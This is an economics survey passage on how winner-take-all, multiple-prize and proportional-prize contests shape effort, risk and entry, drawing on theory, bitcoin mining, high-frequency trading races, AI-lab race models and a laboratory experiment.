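# Winner-take-all, ranked and shared prizes in technology competition

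## What a contest is and how its prize can be divided

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover and are rewarded according to how well they perform relative to one another. Drug companies racing for a patent are in a contest, and so are lobbyists, litigants, armies and football clubs. Luis Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* lists the parts: a set of contenders, the actions they take before anyone receives the prize, the prize itself, a rule that turns their actions into chances of winning, and the costs. Technology competition fits this description well because a firm cannot recover its research spending, whether or not it comes first. How hard the rivals try and what they try depend a good deal on whether the winner gets the whole prize, several ranks get something, or everyone gets a share.

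Suppose three firms, A, B and C, compete for a prize worth 1 (the unit might be a billion dollars). Each firm chooses a level of effort, and each unit of effort costs 1, so an effort of 0.2 costs 0.2. This cost is sunk, so a firm that loses does not get it back. A firm's payoff is what it receives from the prize minus what it spent.

### Dividing a prize of 1

A list of numbers, one for each rank, describes a prize that depends only on finishing order. In a winner-take-all contest among three firms, the list is (1, 0, 0), and the top performer gets everything. A multiple-prize contest pays fixed amounts to several ranks. For example, if the list is (1/2, 1/2, 0), first and second place receive the same amount and third place receives nothing. In both types of contest, the margin of victory does not affect what each firm receives.

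A proportional-prize contest has no such list, because each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total performance. Suppose for now that performance equals effort, and that A spends 0.3, B 0.2 and C 0.1. The total is 0.6, so A gets half of the prize, B a third and C a sixth. Under the three arrangements, the same efforts give quite different payoffs after effort is subtracted.

| Arrangement | A (spends 0.3) | B (spends 0.2) | C (spends 0.1) |
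|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Proportional shares | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In the middle row, B does better than A because they collect the same prize but A put in more effort. Firms would soon change these efforts once they knew the arrangement, so the choice of arrangement matters.

A lottery contest is closely related to a proportional-prize contest, but its prize is indivisible, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Firm A would then have a 1/2 chance of receiving 1 instead of a certain 1/2. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) uses a single formula for both, whose result is a probability of winning in the lottery and a share of the prize in the proportional contest. The two contests are identical for a firm that cares only about its average payoff,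 but people in experiments treat them differently.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, use a standard definition to compare how unequal rank-based splits of a fixed budget are. One split is more unequal than another if the running total of its prizes, added from the top rank down, is at least as large at every rank. The running totals are 1, 1, 1 for (1, 0, 0) and 1/2, 1, 1 for (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the first split is more unequal. Equivalently, moving money from a lower rank to a higher one always makes a split more unequal. Kim and colleagues leave out splits that pay the last-placed firm because, they argue, such a payment only weakens incentives. With those splits excluded, the most equal split for three firms is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, use the same ordering but call the more unequal contest "more competitive".

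With four or more firms, some pairs of splits cannot be ranked by how unequal they are. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) has a bigger first prize than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but its top two prizes total 0.8, compared with 1 for the second split. A result about "more unequal prizes" therefore does not apply to that pair.

### Equilibrium, and why firms randomise

Economists predict effort by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. In many contests, the equilibrium is a single effort level for each firm. The relevant exception is the all-pay contest, in which prizes go strictly by rank and every firm bears the cost of its effort, win or lose.

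If the prize is (1, 0, 0) and all three firms plan to spend 0.3, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the tie. But any one of them could spend 0.31 and win for certain, so 0.3 each is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out 0.31 and each higher amount, until the firms are spending so much that one of them would rather spend nothing. It is also not an equilibrium for one firm to spend while the other two sit out, because the lone spender would cut its effort to almost zero and a rival could then overtake it by spending slightly more. Baranski and Goel show in their proof that any predictable effort gives a rival a reason to outbid it narrowly.

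In the equilibrium that remains, each firm draws its effort at random. For three identical firms that all behave alike, the chance that a firm spends at most x is the square root of x. For example, a firm that spends 0.25 outspends each rival half of the time and both rivals a quarter of the time, so its expected winnings are 0.25, exactly what it spent. The same holds for every effort between 0 and 1, so no firm has a reason to prefer one level to another, and each makes zero profit on average.

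A firm's research budget can be treated as random if rivals cannot predict it closely enough to spend slightly more. Private information can create some of this unpredictability. When firms' costs differ and each firm knows only its own, Baranski and Goel find that more efficient firms always outspend less efficient ones, and that a firm randomises only because it might be facing a rival of its own type. Enough luck in the contest also removes the need to randomise, because slightly more effort no longer turns certain defeat into certain victory.

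### From effort to victory

The contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning, or into shares. Three are in common use.

Under the simplest rule, used in the all-pay contest with a single prize, the firm that exerts the most effort always wins, and firms tied for the most have equal chances.

Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying, introduced the ratio form in 1980. If x_i is the effort of firm i, its chance of winning is

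p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + x_3^r).

The exponent r measures decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in effort raises a contestant's chance of winning or share of the prize. At r = 1 the formula gives the lottery contest, in which A, B and C have chances of 50%, 33% and 17%. A's chance rises to 64% at r = 2 and 98% at r = 10. As r falls towards zero, the outcome becomes a pure lottery in which effort has no influence, and as r grows without limit, the contestant with the highest effort wins (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Contest Functions*).

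In the logit form a firm's chance depends only on the differences between efforts:

p_i = e^(k·x_i) / (e^(k·x_1) + e^(k·x_2) + e^(k·x_3)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and k measures decisiveness. The table gives A's chance of winning under the three formulas, with r = 1 and k = 5, first for the original efforts, then with every effort doubled, then with 0.3 added to every effort.

| Efforts of A, B, C | Highest effort wins | Ratio form | Logit form |
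|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 100% | 40% | 51% |

Winning chances stay the same in the ratio form when every firm's effort is doubled, and in the logit form when the same amount is added to every firm's effort. Which property is more sensible depends on what "effort" stands for. If it is money, the ratio form has the advantage that switching from dollars to euros doesn't change the result. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists this property as one of three axioms that together single out the ratio form. The other two are that a firm's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals', and that third parties do not affect the odds between two contestants. If effort stands for a date of arrival, differences are more natural, because a six-month lead is the same length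 in any decade. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the logit form for that reason. In its model, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

The two formulas also differ in how they treat a firm that makes no effort. In the ratio form, such a firm has no chance of winning if any other firm spends anything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw. If all sides spent nothing, the smallest effort by one of them would win it the whole prize, so mutual restraint can never be an equilibrium. Under the logit form, C would keep a 12% chance in the three-firm example even if it cut its effort to zero. Mutual restraint can then be an equilibrium. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, with a prize of 100 and k = 0.04, two rivals both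 spend nothing and neither would gain by starting.

These formulas don't explain where the luck comes from. One possible source is performance, which can depend on chance as well as effort. In *Rank-Order Tournaments*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) model a worker's output as the skill the worker has invested in plus a random term beyond anyone's control, and the highest output wins. Jia and colleagues show that this model produces exactly the logit form if the random term follows the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. So a contest can award prizes strictly by rank and still depend heavily on chance if performance varies randomly.

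### The prize gap and decisiveness

The phrase "winner-take-all" is often used without separating the prize gap, which is how much more the winner receives than the losers, from decisiveness. Usage varies in the literature, where He and colleagues reserve the phrase for the limit in which r is infinite, while Cason and colleagues also apply it to the lottery contest, because there too a single contestant receives the whole prize.

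Bitcoin mining has an enormous prize gap and is close to a lottery. Miners run computers that guess at the solution to a puzzle. The first to solve it receives the whole reward for that block of transactions, currently 3.125 bitcoin plus fees, and the others get nothing for their electricity. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. *比特幣單獨礦工挖出區塊 罕見獲逾3枚BTC區塊獎勵* (方, 2026) reports that a lone miner with about 0.011% of the network's power won a full block in August 2026. The win was lucky, but a miner with that much power should win a block about every 64 days. *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) counted 41 wins by independent miners by late November.

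Most miners prefer a steadier income, so they join pools, which combine their computing power and share the reward whenever the pool wins, as *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) describes. For members, this turns a lottery into a nearly proportional prize, while the puzzle and the reward stay the same.

High-frequency trading is the reverse case, with high decisiveness but a small prize gap in each race. When a share price moves on one exchange, trading firms race to trade against out-of-date prices elsewhere before anyone can cancel them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. The most common winning margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The earlier message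 nearly always won, although in about 4% of races the exchange's own computers processed a slightly later message first. The average race was worth only about £2, but there were 537 races a day in the average large company's shares, and the researchers put the worldwide stakes at around $5 billion a year.

The distinction matters because a firm deciding whether to spend a little more will roughly multiply how much the extra effort would improve its chances by how much it stands to gain from winning. Even a huge gap between prizes adds little effort if effort barely changes the odds. In the Lazear and Rosen model, as Maloney (2003) explains in lecture notes, effort depends on the spread between prizes and not on their average level. Paying every firm an extra 0.5 regardless of rank would not make any of them work harder, though it might lead more firms to enter. Some models of AI competition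 also separate the prize gap from the effect of effort on the odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses one parameter, from 0 to 1, for the winner's advantage and another for the technological uncertainty that weakens the link between being ahead and winning.

### Prizes that someone designs

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive design. The railway could decide what counted as winning and what the winner got. Much of contest theory is written from the point of view of such an organiser. For example, in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) ask how an organiser with a fixed sum should split it among ranks to get the most effort from contestants.

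Often there is no organiser, and nobody chose how much of a new market the leading firm would capture or how easily customers could switch to the second-best product. Cason and colleagues observe that proportional prizes arise naturally in settings such as profit sharing, whereas people who design contests have usually paid fixed awards to the top performers. Patents are an intermediate case, because legislators give the first inventor exclusive rights but the value of those rights depends on the market. A prize committee can directly apply advice about the ideal split. When the market sets the prize, that advice is useful only if a law, contract or technical choice can change the split. Otherwise, the theory is useful for predicting behaviour.

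Contest theorists have studied effort more than any other outcome, but organisers and governments also have reason to ask about others, such as risk. Kim and colleagues note that the entrants at Rainhill ranged from Cycloped, which was fairly predictable because a horse powered it, to Novelty, an untried design that might have been extraordinary or might have failed spectacularly. Rocket, which combined several recent innovations, won. The entrants chose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work, and the split of the prize can influence both choices.

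The division of the prize also affects who enters. A firm that expects to finish third has little reason to join a contest that pays (1, 0, 0). *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports an experiment in which proportional prizes drew more entrants than a winner-take-all tournament did.

A contest can also harm people who never entered it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London data that ending the speed races would cut the cost of trading by 17% for investors who were not racing. In Gan's model of AI labs, the harm spreads further because a catastrophe at one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain.

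## How dividing a prize by rank changes effort

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela consider his answer rather arbitrary because he never said what the organiser wanted to achieve. Most economists who have since worked on the problem assume that the organiser wants as much total effort as possible. Even then, the best split can be a single prize, a few prizes or a prize for everyone except the last, depending on how costs rise with effort, what the firms know about one another and how luck affects the ranking.

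### Identical firms bear the same cost under every split

Take an all-pay contest among n identical firms that know each other's costs. The prizes add up to 1, and the last-placed firm gets nothing. Each firm draws its effort at random from a range that must begin at zero. If the range began any higher, a firm that drew the lowest effort would be certain to come last, so it would do better to spend nothing.

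A firm that spends nothing makes no profit. A firm randomises only between equally profitable effort levels, so every level it might draw must also bring zero profit on average. Since the n firms are identical, each can expect to win 1/n of the prize, and its expected spending must equal that share. This holds for any split, so with three firms, each spends a third of the prize on average whether the winner takes everything or the top two share.

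If cost is linear, so that every unit of effort costs the same, an expected cost of 1/3 means an average effort of 1/3. The organiser then has no reason to prefer one split to another. Barut and Kovenock proved this in 1998 for any number of identical firms.

### More unequal prizes spread effort out

The split changes how much effort varies but not its average cost. Let q be the chance that a firm's effort beats that of a given rival. Under (1, 0, 0), the firm has to beat both rivals, so its expected winnings are q². Under (1/2, 1/2, 0), it collects 1/2 unless both rivals beat it, so its expected winnings are q − q²/2. Expected profit is zero at every effort level, so these formulas also give the firm's cost at each q.

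At q = 0.5, the firm bears a cost of 0.25 in the winner-take-all contest and 0.375 when the top two share. At q = 0.9, the costs are 0.81 and 0.495. They are equal at q = 2/3. A single prize therefore leads firms to do less when they draw a low or middling effort and much more when they draw a high one. In equilibrium, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average cost is 1/3 in both contests. With linear costs, the standard deviation of effort is exactly twice as large under the single prize.

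This spread matters when costs are not linear. Suppose an effort of x costs x². This cost is convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. A firm that always makes an effort of 0.5 pays 0.25, while a firm that switches between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 pays 0.5 on average. Because competition fixes the expected cost at 1/3, spreading effort out lowers average effort. With a concave cost, such as the square root of x, each extra unit costs less than the one before. Spreading effort out then makes the same average effort less costly, so competition raises average effort.

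| Cost of an effort x | Average effort, (1, 0, 0) | Average effort, (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of x (concave) | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| x (linear) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| x² (convex) | 0.500 | 0.555 |

Efforts can't be compared across rows because the cost curves differ. Within a row, the single prize produces 50% more effort with the concave cost and 10% less with the convex one.

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) showed in *Turning Up the Heat* that when identical firms have convex effort costs, making prizes more unequal always lowers effort. Winner-take-all therefore produces the least effort, and paying every firm except the last an equal prize produces the most. With concave costs, making prizes more unequal raises effort, so winner-take-all produces the most.

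Fang and colleagues also show that other ways of intensifying competition discourage effort when costs are convex. One is to add rivals. If a fourth firm joins the winner-take-all contest with cost x², average effort falls from 0.50 to 0.40, although total effort rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.6. Another is to merge small contests into a large one. Suppose two pairs of firms each compete for a prize of 1. If the organiser puts all four firms into one contest with two prizes of 1, each firm's expected winnings stay the same, but average effort falls from 0.67 to 0.64. They conclude that softer grading curves and promotions with less steep rewards, which critics often see as lax, can raise output as well as reduce inequality.

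### When firms know only their own ability

Real rivals differ, and each usually knows its own strengths better than its rivals' strengths. Moldovanu and Sela model this by giving each firm a cost per unit of effort that only the firm knows. In one of their examples, three firms each have a unit cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Abler firms have lower unit costs and always make more effort. The table applies their formulas to a few firms from this range.

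| Unit cost | Chance of first place | Chance of second place | Effort, (1, 0, 0) | Effort, (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the ablest) | 100% | 0% | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 32% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Average over all firms | 33% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The third row shows why weaker rivals give up when only first place wins a prize. A firm with a unit cost of 0.9 has a one-in-five chance of being abler than a given rival, and so a one-in-25 chance of being abler than both. Its expected winnings from a single prize are 0.04, and it would lose money on average if it spent more than that. It is eight times as likely to come second as first, so a second prize gives it a reason to make an effort. Moldovanu and Sela compare a single prize to an exam in which the best student gets an A and everyone else fails, where most students would not bother to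 study.

A second prize reduces the ablest firm's effort. That firm is almost certain to win, and its incentive is the difference between what it receives for winning and what it receives if a rival of similar ability overtakes it. If second place pays as much as first, the firm loses no prize money by being overtaken.

With linear costs, the top end of the ability range matters more, so a single prize yields higher average effort. Moldovanu and Sela prove this for any distribution of ability, and also for concave costs. The answer changes from "any split" to "one prize" because a single prize shifts expected winnings from high-cost firms to low-cost firms, which get more effort out of each pound they spend. Low-cost firms keep some of their winnings as profit, which identical firms could not do, but not enough to cancel the gain in effort.

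Unequal rivals do not always produce less total effort, even when the weaker firms try less. In the example, the winner-take-all contest discourages the weaker firms most but still has the higher average effort. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) found no robust theoretical basis, at least in one-shot contests, for the common claim that differences between rivals reduce total effort. In some standard models, making the rivals less alike raises total effort.

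Moldovanu and Sela assume a continuous range of abilities, so neither their result nor the one for identical firms covers the case where there are only a few types of firm. Baranski and Goel show that if every firm draws its type from the same distribution, and there are at least two possible types, a single prize is strictly better than any other split with linear costs and remains best with concave ones. In that setting, this disproves a conjecture in a survey by Dana Sisak that several prizes might be best even with linear costs. Baranski and Goel's formulas also imply that the advantage is small when the types have nearly the same costs, so although a little uncertainty breaks the tie found with identical firms, the choice of split still matters little.

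In a contest with linear costs and five firms, each either efficient or inefficient, only transfers of prize money to first place always raise total effort. Moving money from third prize to second raises it only if the chance that a firm is inefficient is below 75%, and moving money from fourth prize to third only if that chance is below 50%. More unequal prizes encourage efficient firms and discourage inefficient ones, so the overall effect depends on how many of each there are.

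A second prize can increase average effort when costs are convex. When Moldovanu and Sela change the cost in their three-firm example so that it rises with the square of effort, the best division is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. The improvement is modest. By their formulas, average effort is about 0.57 with a single prize, 0.60 with the best division and 0.59 with two equal prizes. An organiser who offered a single prize instead of the best division would lose about 4% of the effort.

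Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, found the exact condition under which one prize is still best. In an example where cost again rises with the square of effort and the value that firms place on the prize is spread evenly from zero upwards, winner-take-all is best for up to four firms and stops being best at five. Two prizes are better in Moldovanu and Sela's three-firm example largely because the firms vary less. Their least able firm has only twice the costs of the ablest, which makes the firms fairly close to identical, and identical firms with convex costs respond best to sharing. Zhang's range includes firms that barely want the prize, and the best contest is more intense when ability varies more.

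### Contests with many entrants

If costs are convex, a single prize becomes a less attractive way to encourage effort as the number of entrants grows. With thousands of entrants, almost none has a realistic chance of coming first. Effort is concentrated among the very few that do, for whom another unit of effort is most expensive.

Olszewski and Siegel (2015), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, work out which prizes maximize effort in very large contests, where each entrant can predict fairly well where it will finish. Raising the prize at one rank makes entrants just below it compete harder, but entrants above it relax because that prize is now a better fallback. When costs are convex, meaning each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, effort is highest with many prizes that decline gradually with rank. If the first unit of effort costs almost nothing, nearly every entrant should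 receive a prize.

In their worked example, costs rise with the square of effort and abilities are spread evenly. If the organiser does not limit the top prize, the best schedule gives the top entrant four times the average prize, an entrant at the 90th percentile about three times the average, and the median entrant half the average. With linear or concave costs, the best schedule gives the largest possible prize to as many entrants as the budget allows, and nothing to the rest. If prize size is unlimited, this means a single grand prize.

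Olszewski and Siegel find that risk aversion is another reason to offer many prizes. A risk-averse entrant values its first £1 million more than its tenth, so a huge top prize draws less effort than its size suggests. In their example of risk-averse entrants with linear costs, the bottom half get nothing, and prizes for the top half rise smoothly with rank to six times the average.

### When luck affects the ranking

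In the models discussed so far, the firm that makes the most effort always comes first. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) instead models performance as effort plus a random shock, as in the Lazear and Rosen tournament. If the shocks vary enough, identical firms all make the same effort, and the shocks alone determine their ranking.

When luck affects the ranking, the shape of the cost curve no longer influences which split is best, as it did for identical firms without luck. All of the firms make the same effort, so there is no variation in effort for a convex cost to penalise. The best split depends instead on how often a little more effort would move a firm past the next rival, which depends on how far apart the shocks tend to be at each rank.

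If the three firms' shocks follow a normal distribution or any other symmetric one, a little extra effort raises a firm's chance of coming first by exactly as much as it raises its chance of avoiding last place. The single prize offers 1 for coming first, while (1/2, 1/2, 0) offers only 1/2 for avoiding last place, so the single prize gives each firm twice as much reason to try a little harder.

Suppose instead that shocks follow a power law, where the chance that a shock exceeds x is 1/x, so one in ten is larger than 10 and one in a hundred is larger than 100. The luckiest firm is then often so far ahead that slightly more effort from the others wouldn't change who wins. The unlucky firms are bunched together at the bottom, where a small improvement often does change the order. Per unit of extra effort, a firm gains 1/6 in expected winnings from a single prize and 1/4 when the top two share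 it. With ten firms, sharing the prize equally among the top nine gives each firm five times the incentive that a single prize does.

In general, the best split depends on the failure rate of the shocks. For a shock of size x, this is the probability density at x divided by the chance that the shock is at least that large. If the failure rate rises with x, as it does for the normal distribution and the extreme value distribution behind the logit form, large shocks quickly become rare and one prize is best. If it falls throughout, as it does for a power law, the best split pays everyone except the last firm equally. If it is constant, as it is only for the exponential distribution, every split that gives nothing to the last firm works equally well.

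Many heavy-tailed distributions have a failure rate that rises and then falls. Drugov and Ryvkin give two examples with ten firms. In one, the organiser should divide the prize equally among the top three, and in the other, having four winners or five is equally good. The best number of winners in such cases grows with the number of firms.

People may also dislike losing more than they like winning. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, add this loss aversion to the same kind of tournament and find that it either moves the best split further towards sharing or leaves it unchanged. If fewer than half of the contestants can win anything, loss aversion makes contestants try less hard. If more than half receive the same top prize, it makes them try harder, because extra effort mostly helps them avoid being among the minority who miss out.

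### Total effort, the best entry and social value

All these results concern total or average effort, which are equivalent when the number of firms is fixed. An organiser that plans to use only the winning design may not care about the total. In the contest without luck between three identical firms, the expected effort of the top firm is as follows.

| Cost of an effort x | Highest effort, (1, 0, 0) | Highest effort, (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
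|---|---|---|
| Square root of x (concave) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| x (linear) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| x² (convex) | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The single prize produces the better top entry in every row, including the convex one, where it produces less total effort. More unequal prizes spread effort out, which raises the best of several entries. Olszewski and Siegel reach a similar conclusion for large contests. They find that a few prizes of the greatest possible size maximise the highest efforts, whatever the shape of the costs and however the entrants feel about risk.

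*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), models several organisers competing for the same contestants, who have linear costs of effort and choose which contest to enter. An organiser that wants the most total effort, or the best single effort, should offer one prize no matter what the other organisers do. An organiser that wants as many participants as possible above a certain skill level should give equal prizes to the top several finishers.

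More effort does not necessarily benefit society, because effort uses up resources. In an all-pay contest among three identical firms, their combined costs equal the whole prize on average, however it is split. If the firms are all developing the same vaccine and only the best version will reach patients, most of the losers' work is duplication, and the highest effort matters more than the total. If they are working on different treatments, or if the losers' discoveries help later researchers, total effort is a better guide to the social benefit. Moldovanu and Sela observe that sponsors of technology prizes often want more activity across a whole field, not just one outstanding entry.

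Effort can also be wasteful, as with lobbying, where the public would prefer contestants to do as little as possible. With private abilities, linear costs and at most two prizes, two equal prizes minimise effort. More research is usually worth having, but a firm's reward for winning a market can exceed what its research adds for everyone else. In that case, a prize split that raises effort can make society worse off.

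### Which assumptions fit research and development

The shape of the cost curve depends on what "effort" measures. If effort means money spent, cost is linear by definition. If it means technical progress, the shape depends on the returns to research spending. Diminishing returns make the curve convex, for example when a laboratory has already hired the best specialists and tried the most promising experiments. Increasing returns make it concave, for example when a firm has to build an expensive facility before it can run any experiments, but each experiment then costs little.

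Many research projects probably have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Kim and colleagues note that economists have mostly studied costs that are concave throughout or convex throughout, although mixed shapes are relevant to many applications. For a race between a few well-funded firms that have already paid their set-up costs, convex costs seem the more natural assumption. But the examples with private ability suggest that convexity makes only a small difference when there are few rivals, and may not be enough to justify dividing the prize.

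The noise is harder to judge. Ryvkin and Wu list research and development among the settings with heavy-tailed shocks, along with sales of creative products and returns on venture capital. This seems to support sharing the prize, but sales and investment returns measure what the winners received, not how well they performed. If a slightly better product captures most of a market, revenues will be extremely unequal even when quality varies very little. Such data can reflect the division of the prize as much as the luck in the contest, and only the luck matters for Drugov and Ryvkin's result.

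It also matters whether luck adds to effort or multiplies it. In Drugov and Ryvkin's model, a lucky break adds the same amount to a firm's result however much work the firm has done. In research, a good idea is often more useful to a team with the staff and equipment to develop it, so multiplication may be more realistic. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same theorem applies to the logarithm of the shock. The logarithm of a power-law shock is exponentially distributed, and for that distribution every split that gives the last firm nothing is equally good. If the shock is lognormal, another common heavy-tailed distribution, its logarithm is normal, and a single prize is best. Evidence that research outcomes have heavy tails is therefore not enough to show that sharing the prize would increase effort.

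Finally, these models assume that firms can't choose how much risk they take, but a research team can often choose between a safe project and a long shot. Kim and colleagues find that when rivals can choose their own risks, no way of dividing the prize produces more average effort than a single prize. This holds for concave, convex and simple mixed costs.

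## What happens when the prize is shared in proportion to performance

When firms share a prize in proportion to performance, a narrow lead earns only a slightly larger share, whereas under ranked prizes it can be worth the entire gap between two prizes. Sharing therefore gives identical firms less reason to outspend one another. But it also pays firms that would never come first, which can bring more of them into the contest.

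### How much each firm spends

Suppose n firms compete for a prize V, performance equals effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. If a firm makes an effort of x and its rivals make a combined effort of Y, its profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort increases what the firm receives by V·Y/(x + Y)². This gain shrinks as x grows, so the firm should add effort until the gain has fallen to 1, the cost of the extra unit. If all n firms make the same effort, Y is (n − 1)x and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each firm's equilibrium effort is therefore

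x = (n − 1)V/n².

With three firms and a prize of 1, each spends 2/9, receives a third of the prize and keeps 1/9 (about 0.111) as profit. If one firm alone raised its spending to 3/9, it would receive 3/7 of the prize, but its profit would fall to 0.095. If it instead cut its spending to 1/9, its profit would fall to 0.089.

The three firms together spend two-thirds of the prize's value, whereas in the all-pay contest with linear costs they spend its full value on average. As more firms join, each spends less but the total rises, from half of the prize's value with two firms to nine-tenths with ten.

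In a lottery contest, x/(x + Y) is the firm's chance of winning the whole prize rather than its share of it. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about its average payoff, therefore faces the same calculation and also spends 2/9. Unlike the shared prize, the lottery leaves one firm with a profit of 7/9 and the other two with losses of 2/9 each.

### Decisiveness and the amount at stake

Sharing a prize does not always weaken competition. If n firms share a prize V in proportion to their effort raised to the power r, as in Tullock's ratio form, each firm's equilibrium effort is r(n − 1)V/n². *The theory of contests* derives this formula for r up to 1. The table applies it to three firms and a prize of 1.

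| Decisiveness r | Effort of each firm | Total effort | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 (proportional) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |

At r = 1.5 each firm still gets a third of the prize, but together the three firms spend as much as the whole prize is worth. Similarly, in a market where customers switch readily to a slightly better product, the leading firms might have equal market shares and still compete away their profits.

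The formula stops working when r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three firms and 2 for two. Above that limit, every firm following the formula would spend more than it receives, so a firm would do better to spend nothing. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) shows that the limit can be higher in a share contest if contestants value each extra pound less than the last. As r falls towards zero, so does effort.

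Effort also falls if less of the prize depends on performance. Suppose the firms compete for only a fraction s of the prize and split the rest equally. The guaranteed part gives them no reason to work harder, so each firm's effort becomes s·r(n − 1)V/n². If half of the prize is guaranteed and r = 1, each of the three firms spends 1/9 of V instead of 2/9.

In the lottery version, s determines the prize gap. With s = 1/2, the winner receives 2/3 and each loser 1/6, a gap of 1/2. Halving the gap therefore reduces the effort of identical, risk-neutral firms by as much as halving decisiveness does. When decisiveness is above the limit, however, lowering r can restore a predictable equilibrium but lowering s cannot, because a firm keeps its guaranteed payment even if it spends nothing.

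### When a chance of the prize differs from a share

Firms that dislike risk treat the two contests differently. In the proportional contest, a firm that correctly predicts its rivals' efforts knows exactly what it will receive, so its attitude to risk doesn't matter. In the lottery, extra effort improves a firm's chance of winning but leaves it worse off if it loses. Suppose three firms would each accept a certain 0.38 in place of an even chance of 1 or nothing, whatever their wealth. Each would spend about 0.18 in the lottery, but still 0.22 in the proportional contest.

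Risk aversion does not always reduce effort in a lottery, and it can make behaviour harder to predict. Cornes and Hartley (2008) give an example in which identical risk-averse contestants have one equilibrium with equal efforts and another with unequal efforts.

Pleasure in winning has the opposite effect. A contestant who would pay 0.1 just to be the winner behaves as if the lottery's prize were 1.1. If all contestants feel this way, each spends 10% more. A proportional contest has no outright winner, so this motive should be weaker there.

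Contestants may also value each addition to their winnings less than the last, while still counting the full cost of their effort. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) shows that either a lottery or a proportional contest can then draw more effort. Effort in a lottery depends on how much contestants value the entire prize, while effort in a proportional contest depends on how much they value a small increase in their current share. If value rises with the square root of winnings, the paper's formulas imply that three contestants spend 15% more in the lottery, four spend the same in both, and five spend 12% more when they share the prize.

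A larger shared prize can even reduce effort. In an example from *Contests with general preferences* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2016), contestants value only what they receive above some minimum. If three firms each need 1 to survive and value the excess by its square root, raising the prize from 3.3 to 6 cuts their effort by about 40%. Each firm competes harder at 3.3 because it receives barely enough to survive, so a small gain is worth more to it than at 6.

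### Effort when everyone has to compete

Cason and colleagues tested the predicted equivalence in their 2020 paper and added a winner-take-all contest for comparison. They recruited 144 undergraduates at Purdue University, who each played 20 rounds of each of the three contests. In every round, a computer paired the students at random and gave each 100 francs of laboratory money. Each student chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100 francs, and the pair competed for a prize of 100 francs.

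The computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to produce a performance. The number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions (low noise) and between 0 and 2 in the others (high noise). In the winner-take-all contest, the student with the better performance won the prize. In the other two contests, a student's share of total performance determined the chance of winning the prize in one and the share of the prize received in the other. Because of the noise, theory predicts a single level of effort in the winner-take-all contest.

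| Contest | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, low noise | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Winner-take-all, high noise | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery, low noise | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery, high noise | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional, low noise | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Proportional, high noise | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

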